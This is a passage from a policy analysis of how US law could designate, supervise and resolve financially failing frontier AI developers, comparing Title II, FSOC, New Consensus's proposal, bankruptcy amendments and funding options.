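A council like FSOC could combine knowledge of AI, banking and computer security, but it might rarely act. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls such committees "cumbersome", and FSOC's four designations support his view. The political independence that Werbach and Zaring wanted would also be hard to achieve now. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, writes that the Federal Reserve is the only exception.

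The FRONTIER Act would give most decisions to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. One official could apply a spending threshold quickly, and the Commerce Department already includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main group for testing advanced models. But the department has little experience judging whether a company can pay its debts, and it traditionally promotes industry's interests.

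In July 2026 Bloomberg reported a third possibility. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization, funded by brokerage firms, that writes and enforces rules for them under SEC supervision. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had just published a similar plan that called for industry funding. It was unclear who would fund the administration's version or what role the SEC would have.

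The plan's prospects were less clear by September. Gadinis described the proposed body as reporting to a Treasury official instead of to the SEC. He also quoted a post in which President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

An industry-funded body could pay for expert staff and write technical rules faster than a government agency, but it may not be independent of the companies that fund it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare it with the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. They want money from outside the industry to pay for the standards. Thomas would rely on a board with a majority of independent members, like FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. He would also have the government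 supervisor set the membership threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to burden or exclude rivals.

These safeguards might work for safety tests, but they are less convincing for financial supervision. An industry body would have to study OpenAI's cash forecasts and contract terms to decide whether the company needed a larger reserve. Google and Anthropic would help fund and govern that body, and both could gain customers if OpenAI failed. Microsoft would have the opposite interest, because it owns part of OpenAI. The body could usefully design the emergency drills, but it should not decide who needs a reserve.

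A better arrangement would divide the work between two agencies. The Commerce Department would keep the list of companies above the threshold and review the technical side of their living wills. The Federal Reserve, which already runs stress tests, would examine the companies' cash and commitments and decide which of them must hold a reserve. The Fed would need the Commerce Department's engineers to tell it, for example, how much computing capacity a developer could give up without losing its customers.

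### Would designation signal a rescue?

If the government designates a developer as systemically important, investors may conclude that it would never let the developer fail. They might then charge the developer less for funding, and the developer could take more risk, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Werbach and Zaring accept that designation can have this effect on banks but think it unlikely for technology companies, because a government bailout would not save a company from a technical disaster. They are right about a hack that destroys customers' data, but their argument is weaker for a developer that has good models and no cash, because a bailout would provide the money it needs.

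The evidence from finance is mixed. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office found that the largest US banks had borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones during the 2008 crisis, but that the advantage had since shrunk or reversed. MetLife went to court to end its designation, and General Electric said publicly that it wanted to end GE Capital's. Both would have had less reason to object if investors' confidence in a rescue had been worth more than supervision cost them. But both faced the prospect of strict capital rules. A designation that required only a report and a living will would cost a developer much less, so even a small funding advantage could leave it better off.

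Much of that advantage might go to the developer's suppliers, because the developer itself gets most of its money from shareholders rather than lenders. If designating OpenAI reduced interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point on the almost $100 billion that its partners had borrowed, the partners would save about $250 million a year. They might then borrow more to build for OpenAI.

A fixed threshold reduces this problem because the government only has to find that a company is large. Officials would make the more alarming finding, that the company's failure would be intolerable, only when they required a reserve. The law should also state that designation, unlike that of a payment utility under Title VIII, gives no access to federal loans. Investors may still doubt this promise until the government has a workable way to let a developer fail.

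### Would heavy duties protect the largest developers?

Regulation often costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. Steele (2026) warns in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that badly designed AI rules could entrench a handful of leading companies and enrich their investors while the public pays.

A high threshold addresses much of this objection. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. A developer that just reaches the $10 billion spending threshold spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on development, so compliance adds 1.5 percent. Compliance would add 50 percent for a start-up that spends $100 million, but the rule would not cover it.

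The threshold does not help a company that has just crossed it and must compete with Google. Werbach and Zaring argue that designated companies could pass their costs on to customers. A dominant cloud company may be able to, but a developer that raised its prices might lose customers to a rival. A reserve would be especially hard on such a developer, which would have to raise the money from investors, while Google could use its advertising profits.

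Google would have an advantage here, but mostly because it is less likely to run out of money. Congress could reduce the burden on newer companies by phasing in the reserve over several years and accepting a binding guarantee from a financially strong supplier instead of cash. It should not exempt them completely, since companies that have grown quickly on investors' money are the most likely to fail suddenly.

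### Putting likelihood and cost in the text

FSOC lost to MetLife partly because Dodd-Frank does not specify whether the council must consider how likely a company is to fail or what designation would cost. A new law should specify whether regulators must consider each.

For the basic duties, officials should not have to consider either. Congress would already have required every developer above the threshold to write a living will, and a company could dispute only whether its revenue and spending were high enough.

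For a reserve, they should consider both, because whether the reserve is worth having can depend on the likelihood of failure. Suppose a developer must hold a $21 billion reserve, which earns 5 percentage points a year less than its investors expect. The reserve then costs $1.05 billion a year. If it would prevent $30 billion of damage in a failure, and the chance of failure is 2.5 percent a year, the expected benefit is $750 million a year, less than the cost. At a 5 percent chance, the expected benefit is $1.5 billion a year, and the reserve is worth having.

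Nobody could estimate those chances precisely, so the law should accept a range. The text could read roughly as follows:

> Before requiring a reserve, the Board shall estimate the likelihood that the developer will be unable to pay its debts within 24 months, the resulting losses to critical users and lenders, and the cost of the reserve, including its effect on the developer's ability to raise money. The Board may state each estimate as a range and need not find that failure is more likely than not.

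The last sentence would let the Fed act on a small chance of serious harm. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to dangerous models, because its standard for acceptable safety measures requires assessors to weigh the probability and size of a model's benefits and risks.

Congress should also set a maximum reserve in the law, for example six months of operating costs. FSOC argued that it could not know what designation would cost MetLife because the Fed had not yet written its rules. With a legal limit, officials could estimate the highest possible cost before deciding. The limit would also make the law easier to defend after *Loper Bright*, because the Fed could point to a power Congress had clearly given it.

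## Writing a resolution law for AI developers

A law for winding down a failed AI developer has to specify when officials may act, who takes over as receiver, for what purpose and with what powers. It also has to specify who pays, what owners and creditors get, what a court may review and how the receivership ends. Congress could copy much of this from Title II, but it would need new text on purpose and funding, because Title II exists to protect financial markets and large banks pay for its losses.

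### What the pending bills contain

As of early December 2026, none of the main federal AI bills would let officials take over a failing developer or make it keep serving its customers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal possible. Customers of a bankrupt developer would instead need someone to keep its models running.

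The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has two provisions worth borrowing. After a shutdown order, a developer would have to preserve the model's weights. When writing the rules, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider moving operations that depend on a model to a backup system or an earlier version. Both provisions concern dangerous incidents rather than insolvency, and the bill creates no receiver.

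In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break their ban. Their summary does not mention who would look after the company's remaining models and customers. The two bills on AI financing, the AI Bubble Transparency Act and the AUDIT AI Act, deal only with disclosure.

### The Won't Get Fooled Again Act

The most direct proposal for a technology version of Title II is New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*. Despite the name, it is a think tank's policy paper and not a bill. It covers banks as well as technology companies, and it would turn failed ones into public institutions instead of rescuing or liquidating them. For an AI developer, the process would be:

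1. **Designation.** A Technology Stability Oversight Council, much like Werbach and Zaring's, designates companies that hospitals, banks, energy companies or public agencies could not quickly replace.
2. **Planning.** Each designated company plans for its own conversion instead of writing a living will. It documents its systems, leaves a copy of its code with a third party and plans how to keep critical services running.
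3. **Takeover.** When a company is "failing or likely to fail", a new receiver, the Federal Digital Infrastructure Corporation (FDIC-Tech), removes its managers and runs it as a bridge company.
4. **Preservation.** FDIC-Tech can forbid anyone to delete models, code or data, even if a contract requires deletion when the company becomes insolvent.
5. **Ownership.** The government takes on the senior debt and receives all the equity. Shareholders get nothing, and executives can lose five years of bonuses and share sales, compared with two years of pay under Title II.
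6. **Conversion.** The developer becomes a nonprofit research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A failed cloud company becomes a public computing utility.

Scientists, officials, civil society groups and employees would sit on the institute's board. The institute would focus on safety research and public models. Academic and nonprofit researchers could use the old company's models under safety rules. Users' data would go into a trust with a legal duty to the users.

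New Consensus proposes funding this with a tax on advanced chips and large training runs. Designated companies would also pay premiums into a Digital Stability Fund, and the riskiest would pay the most.

New Consensus has three main objections to ordinary bankruptcy. A foreign buyer could get the model weights cheaply, a large surviving competitor could absorb the failed company, and a sudden closure could cut off service to hospitals and banks. These worries are reasonable, but a law could address each without creating a permanent public laboratory.

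### When officials may act, and who takes over

New Consensus does not define "failing or likely to fail". European bank law uses the same phrase but lists what it covers, such as a bank that cannot pay its debts or owes more than it owns. Without such a list, officials could disagree about whether the phrase covers a company like OpenAI, which loses money but has plenty of cash.

A vague trigger could also cause a developer to fail, because an investor considering a $20 billion stake would worry that the government might seize the company a month later and cancel the shares.

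Title II's four definitions of default are a better starting point, but they need a time limit and a link to the services at stake. The clause could read roughly as follows:

> The Secretary may seek a receiver if (1) the developer cannot pay its undisputed debts, or within 90 days will be unable to pay them even with all committed funding, and (2) critical users would lose a service that they could not replace in time under chapter 11.

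A developer with $9 billion that loses $3.6 billion a month would run out of money in two and a half months, so it would meet the first condition. OpenAI would not meet it, because it has $130 billion.

New Consensus also calls the official in charge a receiver in one place and a conservator in another. Unlike a receiver, a conservator normally tries to preserve the company. Creditors' rights depend on which it is, so Congress should choose one. A receiver with a bridge company would suit a developer better, because the service can continue without the old company or its debts.

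FDIC-Tech could be a new agency, but a division of the existing FDIC seems preferable. There are only a few large developers, so a separate agency might wait ten years for its first case, and good engineers would not stay. The FDIC already knows how to sort claims and sell a business quickly, and it could borrow engineers from the Commerce Department.

### Keeping the researchers and guarding the models

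New Consensus would forbid mass layoffs at the new institute, but the greater danger is that researchers would resign. The institute could match private salaries only up to "reasonable multiples" of median worker pay. A limit of ten times the median at a well-paid laboratory might hardly matter, but ten times the national median would be roughly $600,000 a year, which rivals could easily beat.

The institute also could not offer stock options, which New Consensus would replace with deferred pay tied to public goals. OpenAI gave its staff $2.6 billion in shares in the third quarter of 2026, or $10.4 billion at an annual rate. Replacing half of that with cash would cost the institute about $5 billion a year, before any spending on computing.

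Some researchers might accept less money to work on safety without pressure to release products. A small institute could more plausibly staff itself this way than a whole commercial laboratory could, and the ban on layoffs would make it harder to shrink a laboratory into an institute. A temporary receiver would only have to keep key staff for a limited time. It could pay them cash bonuses for staying six or twelve months and promise them a share of the eventual sale price.

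The preservation order is the most useful part of the proposal, and a new law should include it. A manager or an angry employee could take just minutes to delete weights worth billions of dollars. But New Consensus would also use the order to override privacy penalties. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies delete models trained on improperly collected data. New Consensus would let the institute keep such models after "sanitizing" them, although nobody has a dependable way to remove particular personal data from trained weights. Congress could instead freeze the model until a judge decides whether the receiver must delete it.

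Giving outside researchers copies of the model weights would make it harder to keep the weights from foreign governments, because every university that held a copy would be another place to steal them from. Researchers could query a model on the institute's own machines with little risk.

### What owners and creditors receive

New Consensus wants to stop the government from overpaying, so it forbids officials to use market value. Its definitions imply this price:

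price = tangible assets + proven intellectual property − liabilities

Officials would value chips at their current resale price and goodwill at zero. "Proven" intellectual property covers only patents and software that have already earned revenue, so a developer about to release a much better model would receive nothing for that model.

Suppose a developer has $30 billion of chips and other tangible assets, $10 billion of proven software and $50 billion of liabilities. The formula gives minus $10 billion, so shareholders receive nothing. But if a rival had offered $70 billion for the whole business, the shares would have been worth $20 billion.

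The shareholders would have a strong claim for that $20 billion. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay "just compensation" for property it takes, and courts normally measure this by market value. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), Congress had ordered officials to acquire a company's lock and dam but to ignore the company's right to collect tolls. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay for that right too, and that courts decide what compensation is just. New Consensus's rule against counting future revenue looks very similar to Congress's instruction to ignore the tolls.

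If the best offer were $45 billion, the company would be insolvent and its shareholders would have little to claim. But creditors could collect $45 billion from a sale and only $40 billion under the formula, so they could sue for the difference. Lenders with collateral would have the clearest case. In *Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v. Radford* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use its bankruptcy power to take away a lender's rights in specific property without paying for them.

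The government has faced such a claim for compensation before. In the 1970s Congress moved the lines of Penn Central and other bankrupt railroads into a new company, Conrail. Penn Central argued that the government had paid far too little, and in 1981 the two sides settled for $2.1 billion.

New Consensus also proposes that the government assume the senior debt. If that means paying it in full, lenders who financed the boom would lose nothing, which is the kind of rescue New Consensus opposes.

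Under Title II's simpler rule, creditors receive what their place in the order of payment allows, and at least what they would have received in a Chapter 7 bankruptcy liquidation. Congress could copy that rule and let competing bids set the price. Shareholders would still normally lose everything, but the reason would be that the company was worth less than its debts, not that a formula ignored part of its value.

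### Building a fund in advance

New Consensus gives no rate for its chip and training taxes and no target for its fund. Its one detailed estimate, for the banking half of the plan, is that a 0.05 percent surcharge on the deposits of the largest banks would raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year. Raising that much would require deposits of $30 trillion to $40 trillion, roughly twice what all US banks hold.

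Suppose Congress wanted a $40 billion fund within five years. That would cover about eleven months of losses at $3.6 billion a month. If companies pay the same amount L at the end of each year and the fund earns 4 percent, then after five years it holds

L × (1.04⁵ − 1) / 0.04 ≈ 5.416 L

Setting this equal to $40 billion gives an annual levy of about $7.4 billion. If OpenAI and Anthropic paid all of it, the levy would take 6.3 percent of their combined annualized revenue of $117 billion. Collecting the money over ten years would lower the annual levy to $3.3 billion, or 2.8 percent of that revenue.

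A tax on a broader base could have a lower rate. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026. A 1.1 percent tax on that spending would raise slightly more than the required $7.4 billion, though the cloud companies would probably pass some of it on to developers.

Either levy could pay for an orderly handover once the fund was full. But after the first year the fund would cover only two months of losses, so the receiver would still need a Treasury credit line, which later levies would repay.

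The levy could not support everything else New Consensus wants. OpenAI's operating costs in the third quarter, excluding stock-based pay, ran at about $84 billion a year, roughly fifty times CERN's budget. An institute that cut those costs by 75% would still spend $21 billion a year. It could charge businesses and license some of its technology, but it would probably earn less as its models fell behind those of commercial rivals. If it kept spending enough to compete with them, the levy would have to be several times larger.

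### Charging companies afterwards

A fund modeled on Title II's Orderly Liquidation Fund would lend first and charge the industry for any loss later, so it wouldn't tie up investors' money for a failure that might never happen. But the failed company would have paid nothing in advance, and the surviving companies would have to cover the loss when investors were already nervous about AI. If the receiver lost $20 billion and recovered it over five years, the survivors would together owe $4 billion a year.

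Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a shared pool with a different purpose. If one company's AI caused a catastrophe and the company could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

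Friedman models the pool on state insurance guaranty associations, which make the remaining insurers in a state pay some of a failed insurer's claims. The pool would normally pay only after the responsible company had used up its own money, so that no company could take risks at its rivals' expense. He expects the companies to watch one another more closely and share safety tools because each could end up paying for another's mistake.

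His pool would compensate victims but would not pay a bankrupt developer's computing bills. Both kinds of funding could be needed at once. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) estimates that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most AI start-ups. The estimate used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic, so it no longer fits a company worth $1.5 trillion, but it may still fit smaller developers.

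Congress could adapt the pool to insolvency, but two features would transfer badly:

- **There are too few members.** A state may have hundreds of insurers, and guaranty associations typically limit each one's annual charge to 1 or 2 percent of premiums. If OpenAI failed and Anthropic paid 2 percent of its $67 billion in revenue, the pool would receive $1.3 billion, enough for about eleven days of losses. Google and Meta could add more, but the total would still depend on a handful of companies that might be in trouble themselves.
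- **Monitoring finances is more sensitive than monitoring safety.** To judge whether OpenAI might fail, Google would want to see its cash forecasts and contracts, which would also help Google compete with it.

Friedman suggests treating the other companies' payments as loans that the responsible company must repay. This idea would transfer well to an insolvency, where the fund could lend to the bridge company and collect from the sale before older creditors received anything.

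| | Advance premiums | Charges afterwards | Shared liability pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | Deposit insurance | Title II | State insurance guaranty associations |
| Does the failed company contribute? | Yes, before it fails | Only through its remaining assets | It pays first, until its money runs out |
| Money available on the first day | Whatever the fund has collected | A Treasury loan | Little, unless members pay in advance |
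| Main weakness | Takes years to build | Bills arrive during a slump | Too few members |

A combination would probably work best. Advance premiums could cover the first three months, about $11 billion at the loss rate above. A Treasury credit line would cover anything more, and AI companies would repay whatever the receiver could not recover from the sale.

### Buying the data centers instead

Unlike New Consensus, Ramzanali would let AI developers, related technology companies and the financial firms that backed them fail without a bailout. If the government did give a company financial relief, he would want the public to get something in return, such as shares.

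Ramzanali would then have public bodies buy data centers that no longer had a viable owner. Companies that borrowed to build them might go bankrupt, and courts might auction the buildings and chips at steep discounts. The federal government could add these assets to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing. Federally funded laboratories already run much of the program's public equipment, and Congress could authorize those laboratories and state computing centers to bid. He also wants the government to keep funding AI research in areas such as medicine and weather forecasting, because companies might cut that research after a crash.

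This plan avoids most of the legal problems in New Consensus's proposal. A public body that wins an auction pays the market price, so it does not take anyone's property. It also does not have to value unreleased models, persuade hundreds of researchers to stay or defend a company against its former shareholders.

The purchases could still help the lenders. If private buyers would pay $4 billion for a data center and a federal laboratory bids $5 billion, the extra $1 billion goes to whoever lent against the building. Ramzanali warns public bidders not to push up prices. Public bidders would also need money for electricity and for replacement chips, since some equipment might be out of date within a few years.

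Ramzanali's plan for a public cloud would make good use of surplus equipment after a crash, but it would not replace a failed developer's service. A bank that used OpenAI's models to screen payments, for example, would get no help from a university computing center in Texas. Congress would need another rule for the weeks when important customers were switching suppliers.

### Ordinary bankruptcy with a few added rules

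Many people would prefer to leave failed developers to the bankruptcy courts. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) argues that no technology company is too big to fail and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Thirteen House Democrats with a much more hostile view of the industry reached a similar conclusion. On October 29, 2026, they introduced H.Res. 1642, a resolution opposing a bailout, led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026).

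Under the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) text, insolvent AI companies should "wind down or reorganize through ordinary bankruptcy processes". The process should promote competition, support workers and consumers, and give priority to pension and retirement savers. Executives who broke the law or took excessive risks should return their gains. The sponsors also oppose emergency loans, guarantees or capital from federal agencies to keep insolvent AI companies operating. They might object to a Treasury loan that kept a bankrupt developer's models running, though a fund that the industry had paid for would conflict less with their position.

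The resolution would not bind anyone even if the House adopted it (Dayen, 2026, *House Progressives Throw Down a Marker*). It has mattered more since the midterm elections, because Waters is likely to chair the House Financial Services Committee (Manríquez, 2026, *'Let Them Fail'*). But the Federal Reserve has made no matching promise. In July, its chairman, Kevin Warsh, criticized past bailouts but did not rule out future intervention (Williams, 2026, *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts*).

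Bankruptcy judges have little experience with companies like OpenAI. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) warns that it may be hard to establish which AI assets a bankrupt company owns, because its own code and data are mixed with licensed parts. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* adds that some assets may be impossible to transfer without a licensor's consent. The first prominent AI bankruptcy of this boom, that of Builder.ai's parent company in 2025, is a poor guide because it centered on alleged fraud.

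Congress could deal with most of these problems by adding a short chapter to the Bankruptcy Code:

- **Early warning.** A developer with less than six months of cash must tell the Commerce Department and prepare a bankruptcy filing.
- **Public interest.** The judge must consider hospitals, banks and other critical users as well as creditors. The Code already has a similar rule for railroads.
- **Model security.** Nobody may delete, copy or sell the weights without the judge's approval, and an independent examiner supervises what bidders can see. Judges already appoint ombudsmen to protect personal data in some sales, as one did when the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025.
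- **Foreign buyers.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases for security risks, reviews every foreign bid automatically. New Consensus wants this too.
- **Licenses.** A buyer can take over data and software licenses without each owner's consent if it keeps to their terms.
- **Continuity loan.** The industry fund can lend to the developer while critical users switch to other suppliers.

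The rule on foreign buyers responds to a 2017 bankruptcy sale. *Preventing Foreign Adversaries from Exfiltrating National Security Technologies Through Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2020) describes how the Chinese company Shenghe Resources gained mining rights at the only US rare-earth mine when the mine's bankrupt owner, Molycorp, sold its assets. The committee can already review bankruptcy sales, and did so before Congress wrote that power into law in 2018. Automatic review would stop a judge from approving a sale before the committee had looked at it.

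This approach needs no new receiver, and the judges who handle other large bankruptcies would apply it. It would probably be enough for a developer that failed alone and filed early. It would work less well if managers refused to file until the cash was gone, or if no buyer appeared and the judge had nobody ready to run the service. Congress could cover those cases with a receivership that officials could use only if Chapter 11 was about to fail.

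### Uniform laws and fair hearings

The Constitution lets Congress pass "uniform Laws on the subject of Bankruptcies". In *Railway Labor Executives' Association v. Gibbons* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down a law written for one bankrupt railroad, the Rock Island. The law required the railroad's estate to pay up to $75 million to employees who had lost their jobs. The Court held that a bankruptcy law for a single named company was not uniform, and that Congress could not avoid the uniformity requirement by relying on its power over interstate commerce.

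An "OpenAI Resolution Act" passed over a weekend would conflict with this decision. Congress may still treat different kinds of debtors differently, and in 1974 the Court upheld a law covering several failing railroads in one region, which led to the creation of Conrail. A law that applied to every developer above a spending threshold, including companies that reached it later, would be much safer legally. Congress therefore has a good reason to pass one before any developer is in trouble.

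The government might argue that a receivership is not bankruptcy, because Congress has long kept failed banks out of the Bankruptcy Code. The states that sued over Title II raised the uniformity problem, but the courts dismissed their claims without ruling on it.

Due process is the other limit. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court let a regulator seize a savings association before giving it a hearing. The Court called this "drastic" but accepted it because confidence in a lender can disappear during an investigation, and because regulators had long acted this way. Neither reason fits an AI developer well, since it has no depositors, its decline would probably take months, and regulators have no tradition of seizing software companies.

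Congress could therefore drop Title II's 24-hour deadline and make freezing the weights and data a separate step from appointing a receiver. A judge could order the freeze immediately, without hearing the developer, for up to 14 days, the usual limit for a temporary restraining order in federal court. Once nobody could delete or sell the models, the judge would have time to hear the developer and its main creditors before appointing a receiver. Shareholders should also be able to challenge the appointment within 30 days, as a seized bank usually can.

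### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the way out

New Consensus models a takeover on the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors. In September 2008, when mortgage losses threatened to make them insolvent, their regulator put both into conservatorship. The Treasury promised them money in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9 percent of their ordinary shares.

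The takeover worked as an emergency measure, because the companies kept financing mortgages throughout the crisis. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called it a "time out", but the companies are still in conservatorship more than eighteen years later.

The 2008 law set no deadline, and Congress has never agreed on what should replace the two companies. The government has also benefited from the arrangement, since the companies drew about $190 billion from the Treasury and have paid it about $300 billion. In 2012 the Treasury and the regulator changed the terms so that nearly all profits went to the government, and shareholders have been suing ever since. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator had acted within its powers, but in 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million for breach of contract.

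An AI conservatorship could become just as hard to end. Agencies might come to depend on the developer's models, officials might like having a say in how it trained them, and Congress might disagree about who should own it. If the developer were losing money, the Treasury would at least have a reason to give up control. New Consensus's plan has no exit, since the public institute is meant to be permanent.

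Conrail is a more encouraging precedent. It began running trains in 1976, and the government sold it to private investors for about $1.65 billion in 1987. But returning it to private ownership took eleven years and cost the public several times the sale price.

An AI law could set a much shorter takeover, because the purpose would be to give critical users time to switch suppliers, and even a bank could probably do that within months. The receiver could have one year to sell or close the business, with one six-month extension if a judge found that critical users still had no replacement. After that, the industry fund would stop lending. Congress could prolong the takeover further only by voting openly for another law.

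### The law clause by clause

| Clause | Title II | What to do | Text for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Default or danger of default, at a financial company | Adapt | Drop the 85 percent test, set a 90-day limit and require a threat to critical users |
| Receiver | FDIC | Adapt | An FDIC division with engineers from the Commerce Department |
| Purpose | Protect financial stability and liquidate the company | Replace | Keep critical services running while users switch, and keep the weights secure |
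| Basic powers | Bridge company, transfers without consent, a 90-day hold on contracts | Copy | The same |
| Powers over models | None | Add | Preservation orders, supervised access for bidders and automatic review of foreign buyers |
| Funding | Treasury loans, with large financial firms paying any loss | Replace | Premiums from AI companies for the first three months, then Treasury loans that the industry repays |
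| Owners and creditors | Fixed order of payment, and at least what a Chapter 7 liquidation would pay | Copy | The same, with competing bids setting the price |
| Court review | One secret hearing with a 24-hour limit | Replace | An immediate freeze, a hearing within 14 days and a right to challenge the appointment afterwards |
| Exit | Up to five years for a bridge company | Adapt | One year, with one six-month extension |
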